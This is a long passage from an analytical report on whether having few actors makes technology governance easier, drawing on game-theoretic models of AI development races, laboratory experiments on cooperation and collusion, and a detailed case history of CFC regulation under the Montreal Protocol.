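| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. The table also shows that knowing about rivals can raise the risk, a result that surprised the authors. A leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes, for example, that an AI built with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

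### What later models changed

In the 2013 model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Its parameter *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* = 1 and 99% of the time if *m* = 10. Publishing capabilities can reveal a wide gap, which makes both states compete less, or a narrow one, which makes both cut safety. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive, so the warning about information holds only for some races.

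Another limit of the 2013 model is that teams choose once and cannot react to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms decide when to stop developing a technology that grows more dangerous as it advances. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. The argument extends to any number of firms. The last one still developing would want to stop, the one before it knows this, and so on back to the first. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, the two-firm model has an equilibrium in which both race until disaster.

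The firms also need to trust each other. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely never to stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The number of firms probably matters here too, because a firm with several rivals has to trust all of them.

Two months later, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modelled pacing, in which firms keep their capabilities from running ahead of safety research. They found that two profit-seeking firms cannot sustain pacing if the risk of disaster is low, because racing is more profitable. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain either racing or pacing. At high risk, they can sustain pacing, but racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Hidden progress makes pacing harder, since a firm can build a lasting lead before its rival notices. At intermediate risk, pacing may therefore depend on how soon each firm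 reveals its internal models.

The apparent conflict with the 2013 finding arises because the two models are about different uses of information. Knowing how far a rival has got can tempt a team to cut corners, whereas a firm that promptly learns a rival has sped up can respond, which gives the rival less reason to speed up in the first place. An agreement would therefore do better to reveal changes of pace quickly than to publish a one-off ranking, though in practice it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

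Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, broadly support the older result on the number of firms. In their model, firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, share a fixed pool of resources. With more firms, a larger share of the pool goes to speed and the chance of catastrophe rises. Past a critical number, firms race even though each expects building AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

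In the same model, however, adding a government project that puts safety first can reduce the risk, partly because private firms respond by becoming more cautious. The effect of an extra actor therefore depends on its goals. Its position in the race may matter too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a model by Stafford and Trager in which a leader with a large enough lead gains by sharing some technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race.

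### What more actors can add

The at-least-one formula also applies to useful acts. If each of five developers has an independent 30% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a method they all use, there is an 83% chance that at least one of them notices it. The others benefit only if whoever notices it tells them, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing encourages secrecy.

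Having fewer actors also means relying more on each one's judgment. In the table of decision rules, a single decision-maker takes the harmful step 16% of the time, while five deciding by majority take it only 3% of the time. A monopoly would end the race and, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, would need less invasive monitoring than an agreement among rivals. But they warn that it could erode national sovereignty. The United States did not use its brief nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, and they see no reason to expect the same restraint from whoever builds the most powerful AI.

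Bostrom and colleagues also raise a historical objection to their own principle of conformity, which is that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, uses this concession to argue that acting alone has mostly been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that excessive deference to authority may have offset the curse in the past.

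Past benefits are weak evidence about technologies whose worst failures would be irreversible, since a rare disaster could still follow a run of good results. The objection is much stronger for whistleblowing, where one person can expose a danger that everyone else has ignored. Rules can limit how many organisations may build or release a dangerous technology while letting many outsiders inspect it and publish what they find. Their warnings would still achieve little unless someone had the authority to act on them.

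## What experiments and statistical studies found about group size

Economists have tested the predictions about group size by paying people to play the public-good game described earlier. In each of several rounds, players receive tokens and decide how many to contribute to the group.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of four and ten in which each token contributed returned either 0.30 or 0.75 to every member. Groups of ten with a return of 0.30 contributed less than groups of four with a return of 0.75, although the total return to the group was 3 per token in both cases. When the return per member was the same, groups of ten contributed at least as much as groups of four.

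Critics replied that ten people are not a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, therefore ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. They could not afford to pay so many people in cash, so most of the students earned course credit and played one round every few days. Anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. At a return of 0.30 per member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. Group size made no clear difference at a return of 0.75.

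But the large groups had much more to gain. At a return of 0.30, full cooperation would have added 10 cents a round to each player's earnings in a group of four and $14.50 in a group of 100. These experiments are good evidence about goods that more people can enjoy without leaving less for others, but they provide little evidence about a fixed benefit that more actors have to share, which is usually the situation in technology governance.

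Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues made that comparison possible in a later experiment, *Public good provision by large groups* (2019). They connected four German laboratories so that up to 100 people could play together for cash, and set the return per member as low as 0.02. The total return in the table is the return per member multiplied by the group size.

| Group size | Return per member | Total return | Average share contributed |
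|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 27% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 2.4 | 20% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 23% |

Weimann and colleagues concluded that Olson was too pessimistic, because groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of eight with a return of 0.25. However, the total return was twice as high in the larger groups. When the total return was 2 in both, groups of 100 contributed half as much as groups of eight. This is more than the almost nothing Olson expected from large groups, but it supports his claim that dividing the same benefit among more people weakens cooperation. Even in groups of eight, contributions fell from 42% in the first round to 13% in the tenth.

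Punishing free-riders is not always harder in larger groups. Xu, Cadsby and colleagues (2021) let players punish individuals and found that this worked in groups of 40 as well as in groups of four when the return per member was the same. Oye worried about retaliation that also hurts members who kept their word, which these players could avoid by choosing whom to punish.

### Two sellers, three sellers and four

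Experiments on price-fixing test a different kind of restraint. Sellers who collude harm their customers, but they face a problem like that of companies trying to slow down together. In *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001), markets had two to five firms, which chose how much to produce, and the price fell as total output rose. Markets with two firms showed some collusion. Markets with three firms produced about as much as theory predicts when each firm considers only its own profit, and markets with four or five firms never colluded.

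Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, pooled earlier experiments, added two of their own with 368 participants, and found that collusion declined from two firms to three and again from three to four. More time does not seem to help larger groups collude. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran markets for 1,200 rounds, pairs of firms gradually learned to collude, but no four-firm market did so permanently.

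Adding firms in these experiments also changes the payoffs. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) measured the incentive to collude by dividing a firm's gain from collusion by its potential gain from cheating. In the standard design, this ratio falls from 0.89 with two firms to 0.64 with four. When they adjusted the game to keep the ratio at 0.64 for two, three and four firms, the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit.

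Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, also held the main payoffs constant but found a large effect of group size. Their participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of two to nine, and the lowest discount factor that could sustain cooperation was the same for every group size. Cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of two and three learned to cooperate as they played more games. Groups of four or more did not, and their members almost never all cooperated at once.

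They attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. If a player thinks each of the others has a 50% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them will is 50% in a pair and 0.4% in a group of nine. This makes trying to cooperate much riskier in the larger group, even though a bargain would be equally stable once everyone had joined it.

The two experiments probably disagree because their games ended differently. Hanaki and Masiliūnas used a fixed 20 rounds, and in theory selfish players cannot sustain collusion up to a known last round, regardless of group size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann ended each game at a random time, so small groups could sustain cooperation, and it could fall as groups grew. Companies and governments rarely know when their dealings will end, so the second design is closer to their situation.

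*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) also found less lasting cooperation in larger groups. In one version of the experiment, a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. People cooperated less than in pairs where both had to cooperate, even though the requirement sounds easier to meet, because each of the four could hope that two others would do it. Barrett's theory of treaties describes a similar problem when a few countries are enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

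The experimenters also changed the size of some groups halfway through. Participants kept to their old habits for a while, then moved toward the level of cooperation usual for the new size. At least in the laboratory, starting with a small group did not keep cooperation high for long after more players joined.

### What talking changes

Most of these players could not talk, whereas governments and companies that want an agreement can usually negotiate. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, tested how much communication matters. In their markets, two to eight sellers each named a price of up to 100, and the seller with the lowest price took all the customers. After at least 20 rounds without communication, the sellers could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

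| Sellers | Average selling price without talking | With talking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 94 | 43 |
| 4 | 6 | 81 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65 | 62.5 |
| 8 | 1 | 55 | 54 |

Eight sellers who could talk to each other kept the price slightly higher than two sellers who could not. With talking, the price fell gradually as the number of sellers rose, without the sharp drop between two sellers and four seen without talking. There were only six markets of each size, and results varied so much among markets with talking that only the difference between two and eight sellers was statistically significant.

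The benefit of talking could also continue after the conversation ended. Groups of four that talked first and then had to stop had an average price of 67 afterwards, compared with 6 in groups that had never talked. In one version of the game run by Boczoń and colleagues, a chat beforehand raised initial cooperation from below 1% to 95%, and later cooperation stayed at about 80%. But the effect disappeared when they lowered the value of future rounds until cooperation was barely worth sustaining.

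These results suggest that a group of four or eight has a reasonable chance of cooperating if its members can negotiate and care enough about the future. The evidence comes mostly from students playing for small sums, with equal payoffs and no staff, shareholders or voters to answer to. It is more useful for identifying mechanisms than for predicting how many companies would be too many to cooperate.

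### Cartels and forests outside the laboratory

Studies of real cartels give less support to the idea that cooperation is easier with fewer actors. Richard Posner's 1970 study of US cases found many cartels in industries that economists would not normally call highly concentrated. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review of cartel research found no simple relationship between concentration and the likelihood of collusion.

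Fonseca and Normann offer an explanation for how small groups could be the best at colluding and still be rare in court records. Researchers see only cartels that firms chose to form and authorities then caught. Two firms may keep prices high without meeting, so they have less reason to risk a fine. In the experiment, groups of four gained most from talking, so they would have had the strongest reason to form an illegal cartel.

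Evidence on how long cartels last is also mixed. In a 1994 study of 52 international cartels from the 1880s to the 1980s, Jaime Marquez found that industry concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, was the only statistically significant factor. Cartels lasted longer in more concentrated industries, but this finding doesn't show the effect of the number of members. How long a modern cartel lasts also depends on antitrust enforcement. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) separated cartels that ended because of antitrust action from those that ended through defection, disagreement or new competitors. They found that cartels became more likely to end after 1995, when authorities stepped up enforcement. A large cartel has more people who might inform on it, so it may end early even if its members could cooperate.

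Connor (2011) found that cartels with support from a third party averaged 15.5 firms, compared with 4.7 for those with no known third party. A trade association, for example, can collect figures and arrange meetings, which offsets some of the difficulty of coordinating many firms. In their 2006 review, Levenstein and Suslow concluded that new entrants and changing economic conditions threaten cartels more than cheating by members does. For technology governance, this suggests that entry barriers may matter more than the initial number of companies.

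Forest studies are closer to governance because villagers limit what they take so that the forest survives. Arun Agrawal and Sanjeev Goyal (2001) studied village forest councils in the Indian Himalaya and found that medium-sized groups were most likely to pay for guards. A small village may not be able to afford a guard, while a large one has more trouble excluding people who do not pay. Wu Yang and colleagues (2013) studied groups of households that monitored parcels of forest in China's Wolong Nature Reserve. They also found that medium-sized groups put in the most effort, and that these groups' forests gained the most tree cover.

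Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom (2004) reviewed research from a network that studies forests in many countries. They found no general rule that smaller or more uniform groups do better. Some differences among members did no harm, and local institutions could reduce the effects of others. They also warned that group size can be a result of success, since a well-run forest may attract members or let a community decide whom to exclude. A researcher who compares group size with forest condition could therefore mistake an effect of good management for its cause.

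The best group size in these villages depended on the cost of a guard and the difficulty of collecting payments, so it cannot be applied to AI companies. But small groups could struggle elsewhere for the same reason. If inspecting a technology has high fixed costs, a few poor states would find it harder to pay them than a larger group would, though five rich companies could afford them.

### What the treaty datasets tested

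Researchers have also built datasets of international regimes. In *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), Edward Miles and colleagues compared 14 regimes, including the one for the ozone layer. They examined whether success depended on how far states' interests conflicted, how well people understood the problem, and how able the parties were to solve it, which included the distribution of power and the quality of leadership. Regimes did worse when interests conflicted strongly and knowledge was poor.

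Helmut Breitmeier, Arild Underdal and Oran Young (2011) combined that work with a second database of environmental regimes. They examined the distribution of power, the roles of states that push for or resist action, knowledge of the problem, decision rules, and the depth of a regime's rules. Their measures of power come closest to the claim about concentration, but they concern influence over the negotiations rather than share of production.

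Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) covered more policy areas by pooling 224 studies of treaty effects. They concluded that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice they compared that was associated with better results. This fits the theory that a treaty needs a way to penalize defection, but it does not show whether enforcement gets harder as more parties join.

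None of these three projects made the number of key actors one of its main explanations, so they neither confirm nor refute the claim. Counting the parties to each treaty would not be an adequate test. Only six of a treaty's 190 parties may make the product, and a treaty may have started with few parties and gained the rest because it worked. A researcher would need to identify the key actors in every regime when negotiations began, then measure agreement, compliance and results separately.

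Such a study would also have to include cases in which no agreement was reached. Most datasets start from existing regimes, so they leave out cases in which negotiations collapsed or never began. Yet reaching an agreement is one of the stages at which the number of actors should matter most. If large groups usually fail at that stage, the few that get into a dataset will be unusually cooperative, and the effect of group size will look smaller than it is.

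### Why history cannot settle the question alone

Few cases resemble AI closely enough to be useful. For *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, Loke looked for attempts by scientists or companies to limit a technology's risks with little government involvement. The search, done during a fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, produced 20 leads. Seven seemed reasonably similar to AI development, and six of those had enough information to study. Several of the six came from biotechnology, so they are not fully independent.

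The two most successful efforts were the biologists' agreement on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and a campaign by the physicist Leo Szilard in 1939 and 1940. Szilard wanted to keep research on nuclear fission from reaching Germany and persuaded colleagues to withhold their results. The field was small enough for him to contact many of the leading scientists personally. But the war also made the danger obvious, and the campaign succeeded only after the US National Academy of Sciences and scientific journals organised a system for holding back sensitive papers.

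Loke identified a small field as one of five factors that seemed to help. The others were an obvious risk, the threat of government regulation, support from gatekeepers such as journals, and support from respected scientists. The most successful attempts had nearly all of them. Even if each factor is simply present or absent, five factors can combine in 32 ways, and six cases can cover at most six. Loke therefore cautions that it is hard to tell how much each factor mattered.

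The cases people cite most often are even less suited to isolating the effect of numbers, because people usually cite them as successes. Successes with few actors can't show how often few actors fail, so a comparison also needs failures with few actors, such as the 1897 fur seal treaty, and successes with many.

Technologies with few key actors also tend to have other features that make them easier to govern. If a technology needs an enormous plant, the cost keeps most newcomers out, but the plant is also easy to find and inspect. A great power that dominates production can put pressure on other producers as well as restrain its own. When a few large companies make a chemical, they may also have the laboratories to develop a substitute, which makes giving up the old one cheaper. If rules succeed in such cases, visible plants, great-power backing or a cheap substitute could explain the success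 just as well as the small number of actors.

Following one technology as the number of its makers changes is more informative than comparing different technologies, because its physical properties and the harm it causes stay roughly the same. Other things still change over time, such as the commercial interests in genetic engineering, which grew along with the number of researchers.

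## What role the small number of CFC producers played

Chlorofluorocarbons are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are only slightly toxic and were cheap to make, so companies used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronic parts. They are also so stable that they drift unchanged up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off them. Each atom can then destroy ozone in two steps:

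Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end, so it can repeat the cycle many times. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and harms people and plants. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974.

Protecting the ozone layer, like limiting climate change, is a total-effort problem, so a small producer that ignores a rule does little harm unless its output grows.

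### Who made CFCs and who used them

The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *1981 World Production and Sales of Fluorocarbons FC-11 and FC-12* (1982) lists 20 companies that reported their output of the two most common CFCs, one of which had stopped production in 1977. The largest was the American company DuPont, with 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs according to Rachel's Hazardous Waste News' *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone* (1986). If DuPont had 25% and no other company had more, the effective number of producers was between 4 (if there were three others of the same size) and 16 (if all the others were tiny).

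The US market was more concentrated. Regulators later gave each company allowances based on what it had made or imported in 1986, and *Apportionment of baseline consumption allowances for class I controlled substances*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists them. Eleven companies had allowances for the five main CFCs. DuPont held 46% of the total by weight, and the effective number of suppliers was a little over 3.

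Production was also concentrated at the level of governments. According to *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald, 1989), reporting companies made 749,000 tonnes of the two main CFCs in 1986. The European Community (EC) accounted for half, the United States for 32% and Japan for about 10%. If the EC is counted as one actor, the effective number of governments is just under 3. But seven EC members made CFCs, and the EC needed their agreement to act as one. The figures also leave out the Soviet Union, which stopped publishing its output in the 1970s.

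CFC users far outnumbered producers and ranged from local repair shops to electronics multinationals. Less than 2% of CFCs escaped during production, and most of the rest escaped when people used, tested or threw away products. According to McDonald, negotiators chose to limit each country's production and consumption because users were too scattered to monitor. They defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a government could calculate it from a few factories' output and its trade records. Easier monitoring is the clearest advantage the regime gained from having few producers.

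Having few producers also made data easier to collect. *Background Factual Papers on Current Production Capacity, Use, Emissions, Trade*, prepared by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) for a 1986 workshop, reports that 21 companies supplied figures covering probably more than 80% of world output of the two main CFCs. When UNEP asked more than 170 governments for information, 18 replied. However, having few producers also encouraged secrecy. In 1988 a British minister told Parliament that figures were not given separately for any EC member (Hansard, 1988). The likely reason is that in a country with one or two producers, a national total would nearly reveal a company's output.

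### From opposition to support

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont first responded to the ozone theory by promising to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, while urging Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better science. Consumers moved faster, and in 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and the United States banned most aerosol uses in 1978.

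The ban left American producers with too many plants and little power to raise prices. European producers kept their aerosol customers, and Maxwell and Briscoe cite an estimate that the ban cost American companies 20% of the world market. World output of the two main CFCs fell from 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to less than 600,000 in 1982. It rose again to 806,000 by 1987 as use grew in other countries and in other products, so the few countries that acted alone had delayed growth in output by about a decade.

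The EC's own rules were weaker. In 1980 it froze CFC production capacity and told its members to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level. They cut it by more than that. But the capacity limit was 480,000 tonnes and producers made only 322,000 tonnes in 1984, so they could have raised output by almost half without breaking the rule.

Falkner reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s. Its scientists identified several candidates, but these were either too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending CFC rules beyond aerosols, and DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to oppose the proposal. New scientific reports then lowered estimates of ozone loss, the Reagan administration showed little interest in further rules,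 and DuPont withdrew funding from its substitutes programme.

In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, soon known as the ozone hole. Nobody had predicted it, and its cause was still in dispute when DuPont changed its position in September 1986 and supported an international limit on CFCs. Two DuPont scientists had modelled the growth of CFC production and concluded that it would cause significant ozone loss. Managers also expected strict American rules, because EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up.

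European companies suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in CFC substitutes. They accepted only a limit that left room for growth. The EC had also been slow to act. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) postponed a full review of its policy until the second half of 1986. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 froze CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989 and required cuts of 20% by 1993 and 50% by 1998. DuPont had wanted a limit without immediate cuts. It supported the treaty anyway, because the alternative was probably a faster phase-out in the United States alone, and because American officials assured it that the terms would not give European producers an advantage.

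In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Britain's largest producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), was unimpressed, and one of its managers said it had long been clear that CFCs would disappear. In December the German company Hoechst also backed an eventual phase-out. EC ministers agreed in March 1989 to end production by 2000, and a day later President Bush announced the same goal for the United States. The parties wrote that date into the Protocol in 1990 and moved it up to 1996 in 1992.

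The number of producers had hardly changed since 1974, so it cannot explain why DuPont opposed regulation for twelve years and then supported it. It may, however, explain why the switch had such large effects.

### Profit, science and divisions within business

Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. CFCs had become a cheap bulk chemical with poor margins. Producers expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill and money to make them. Customers would not pay that price while CFCs were available, so no single producer could create a market for substitutes. An international limit on CFCs would create that market for all of them, and would restrict supply in a way that some 20 competing sellers could hardly have arranged privately.

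Concentration increased this reward because the largest companies could expect to share the new market, while smaller producers, especially in developing countries, would lose theirs. Oye and Maxwell (1994), in *Self-Interest and Environmental Management*, argue more generally that regulation is stable when it benefits the companies it regulates and spreads the costs widely. CFCs made up a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so most users had little reason to fight the regulation.

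This account does not explain well why DuPont kept resisting regulation until 1986, since margins had been poor since the 1970s and the company already had candidate substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe accept this, and conclude that political pressure and scientific knowledge were also necessary. DuPont also had no finished substitute to sell. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported after the 1988 announcement that DuPont's leading substitute, 134a, still faced at least five years of safety tests.

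In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) gives the leading role to a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials, who supplied governments and companies with information and helped them write policy. This account explains the timing better. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, was the only industry member of the panel that reported in March 1988. He and a colleague recommended the phase-out to their managers as soon as the report appeared.

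But other companies had the same evidence and reached different conclusions. Falkner points out that the panel's report did not prove that CFCs caused the losses or require any particular policy, and that most user industries went on defending the 1987 limits. The evidence probably moved DuPont sooner because giving up CFCs cost it little. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and 0.5% of Hoechst's.

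Because CFC production was concentrated, the scientists had fewer people to persuade. Haas argues that by influencing the United States and DuPont, they changed the conditions in which every other government and company made its decision. This effect depended more on DuPont's size than on the total number of producers. If only the twentieth-largest producer had changed its mind, its rivals could have taken its customers.

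Falkner stresses divisions within business. DuPont broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 and again in 1988, which made it easier for governments to demand more. He also credits Hoechst with helping to change the German government's position, and through it the EC's. Hoechst's December 1988 declaration came early enough to have had that effect, but the company announced its more ambitious target of 1995 a month after EC ministers had agreed on 2000.

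Rivalry among producers also affected later rules. DuPont and Atochem invested in HCFCs, close relatives of CFCs that damage ozone less, and lobbied to keep them legal for decades. ICI moved sooner to HFCs, which contain no chlorine but warm the climate. By the early 1990s most European governments wanted to end HCFCs early, while the United States and France defended them.

In Falkner's account, concentration both hindered and helped regulation. The few producers could coordinate more easily than the many users, and they opposed regulation together for more than a decade. But a common front cannot survive the departure of a company that holds a quarter of the market. Having few producers also helped after 1987, when 13 of them pooled their toxicity and environmental testing of substitutes.

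The three accounts are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. The scientific evidence made stricter rules likely, the prospect of selling substitutes made those rules tolerable, and once DuPont broke with the other producers, they could no longer credibly claim that a phase-out was impossible. DuPont's records and interviews are not enough to determine how much each factor mattered, because its managers had an interest in saying that they had simply followed the science.

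### Keeping production from moving elsewhere

A rule that bound only the existing producers could have failed, because CFCs were not very hard to make. The technology was about 60 years old, and local companies in India and Argentina had already used it. Taiwan encouraged its industry to produce CFCs until late 1987. The substitutes, by contrast, had high barriers to entry.

The Protocol also let developing countries delay each cut by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a year. China and India together had about 1.9 billion people, so that limit would have allowed them some 570,000 tonnes a year, about three-quarters of the reported world output of the two main CFCs in 1986. Neither country had joined by late 1989, and McDonald thought they were waiting to see what help they would get.

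Trade rules gave non-members a reason to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members by January 1990 and stop exporting to them by January 1993. They were also to list products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners, and then ban imports of these from non-members. The measures might later extend to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as televisions and computers. Non-members that followed the main rules were exempt. In Barrett's model of treaties, this kind of threat can turn a small agreement into a universal one.

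The concentration of production made the threat of trade restrictions much stronger. Once the United States, the EC and Japan had joined, a country that stayed out and had no plants of its own had few places left to buy CFCs, and one that exported refrigerators would lose its richest customers. Members also gave up little by refusing to sell a product they planned to abandon.

Cutting off supplies was a weaker threat to China and India, which could make CFCs themselves. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the move away from CFCs. Developing countries had argued that they should not have to pay for a problem they had not caused, since industrial countries used more than 80% of the world's CFCs. The industrial countries also promised to ease access to technology but did not require companies to license it, which protected DuPont and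 the other large producers.

China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out CFC production, and both ended it for most uses before their 2010 deadline. Industrial countries could still make limited amounts of CFCs for export to developing ones, which reduced the need for new plants there. The EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) set a schedule for reducing American allowances for these exports.

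Paying producers to close works best when there are few of them and they are easy to find. The payments did not remove the knowledge of how to make CFCs or the demand for cheap foam, and unreported production of one CFC appeared after 2012.

### Few producers or an available substitute

Comparing the different uses of CFCs helps a little to separate the effect of having few producers from that of having a substitute, because the same group of companies supplied all of them. Falkner's account of three user industries shows how much they differed:

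| Use | Main replacement | Who led the change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | Hydrocarbon gases | Makers of sprays | Most European countries were on course for a 90% cut by the end of 1990 |
| Cleaning electronics | Other cleaning methods, or no cleaning | Electronics companies | World use of CFC-113, the main CFC solvent, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | HCFCs, then HFCs | CFC producers | Use of ozone-depleting chemicals rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990 |

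The same producers appear in every row, so their number cannot explain these differences. Progress was fastest where users could find a replacement without waiting for the chemical industry. The fast progress in electronics surprised almost everyone, because producers had warned that CFC-113 would be the hardest to replace. Refrigerator makers worked closely with the CFC producers, waited for their substitutes and moved last.

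Concentration may even have narrowed the search for substitutes. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators that used hydrocarbons, which the established manufacturers had rejected. By 1996 hydrocarbon systems had 90% of the German household market, which seriously set back Hoechst's plans for HFCs.

Having a substitute was not enough by itself to end CFC use either. Hydrocarbons had replaced CFCs in most American sprays by the late 1970s, yet aerosols still took 53% of the EC's sales of the two main CFCs in 1984. Rules and public pressure accounted for the difference. Regulators took much longer to phase out methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, than CFCs, even though it had only four listed suppliers in the United States.

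It is therefore hard to say what would have happened if DuPont had found no substitute for CFCs to sell. The industry would still have been easy to monitor, and DuPont, its largest member, would still have been powerful. But DuPont would probably have used that power to defend CFCs, as it had from 1974 to 1986.

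## How CFC-11 from many small producers was detected and reduced

Manufacturers had used CFC-11, the CFC that reappeared, to make the bubbles in insulating foam. Most of the gas stays in the foam at first and leaks out over decades. Governments had reported almost no new production since 2006, so scientists expected emissions to keep falling as the stock in old foam and equipment, known as the bank, ran down.

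Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that emissions had risen instead. The concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell by 2.1 parts per trillion (ppt) a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 ppt a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. They estimated that emissions were 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year (25 ± 13%) higher in 2014–2016 than in 2002–2012. Changes in air movement between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, where CFC-11 breaks down, could explain up to half of this rise.

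Old foam was an unlikely source of these emissions, because it would have had to leak CFC-11 twice as fast as it did 15 years earlier. Demolishing old buildings releases some CFC-11, but an increase from demolition should have shown up first in the rich countries that used most of the chemical in the 1970s, and US emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, and that at least some of the new emissions came from eastern Asia.

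In June 2018 The New York Times reported that many clues pointed to China. Two weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published *Blowing it* (2018), an investigation in which its researchers had posed as buyers. It reported that 18 factories in ten Chinese provinces admitted using CFC-11, and that producers and traders said most of the country's foam makers did the same because it was cheaper and gave better foam. EIA's *Montreal Protocol must adapt fast to crack down on illegal ozone-killer CFCs* reports that laboratory tests later confirmed CFC-11 in samples from some of these companies. The tests are good evidence that the practice existed, but the claim about most foam makers has weaker support, since a trader selling a banned chemical has a reason to tell customers that everyone buys it.

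In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern mainland China emitted 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase coming mainly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

### From an air sample to a province

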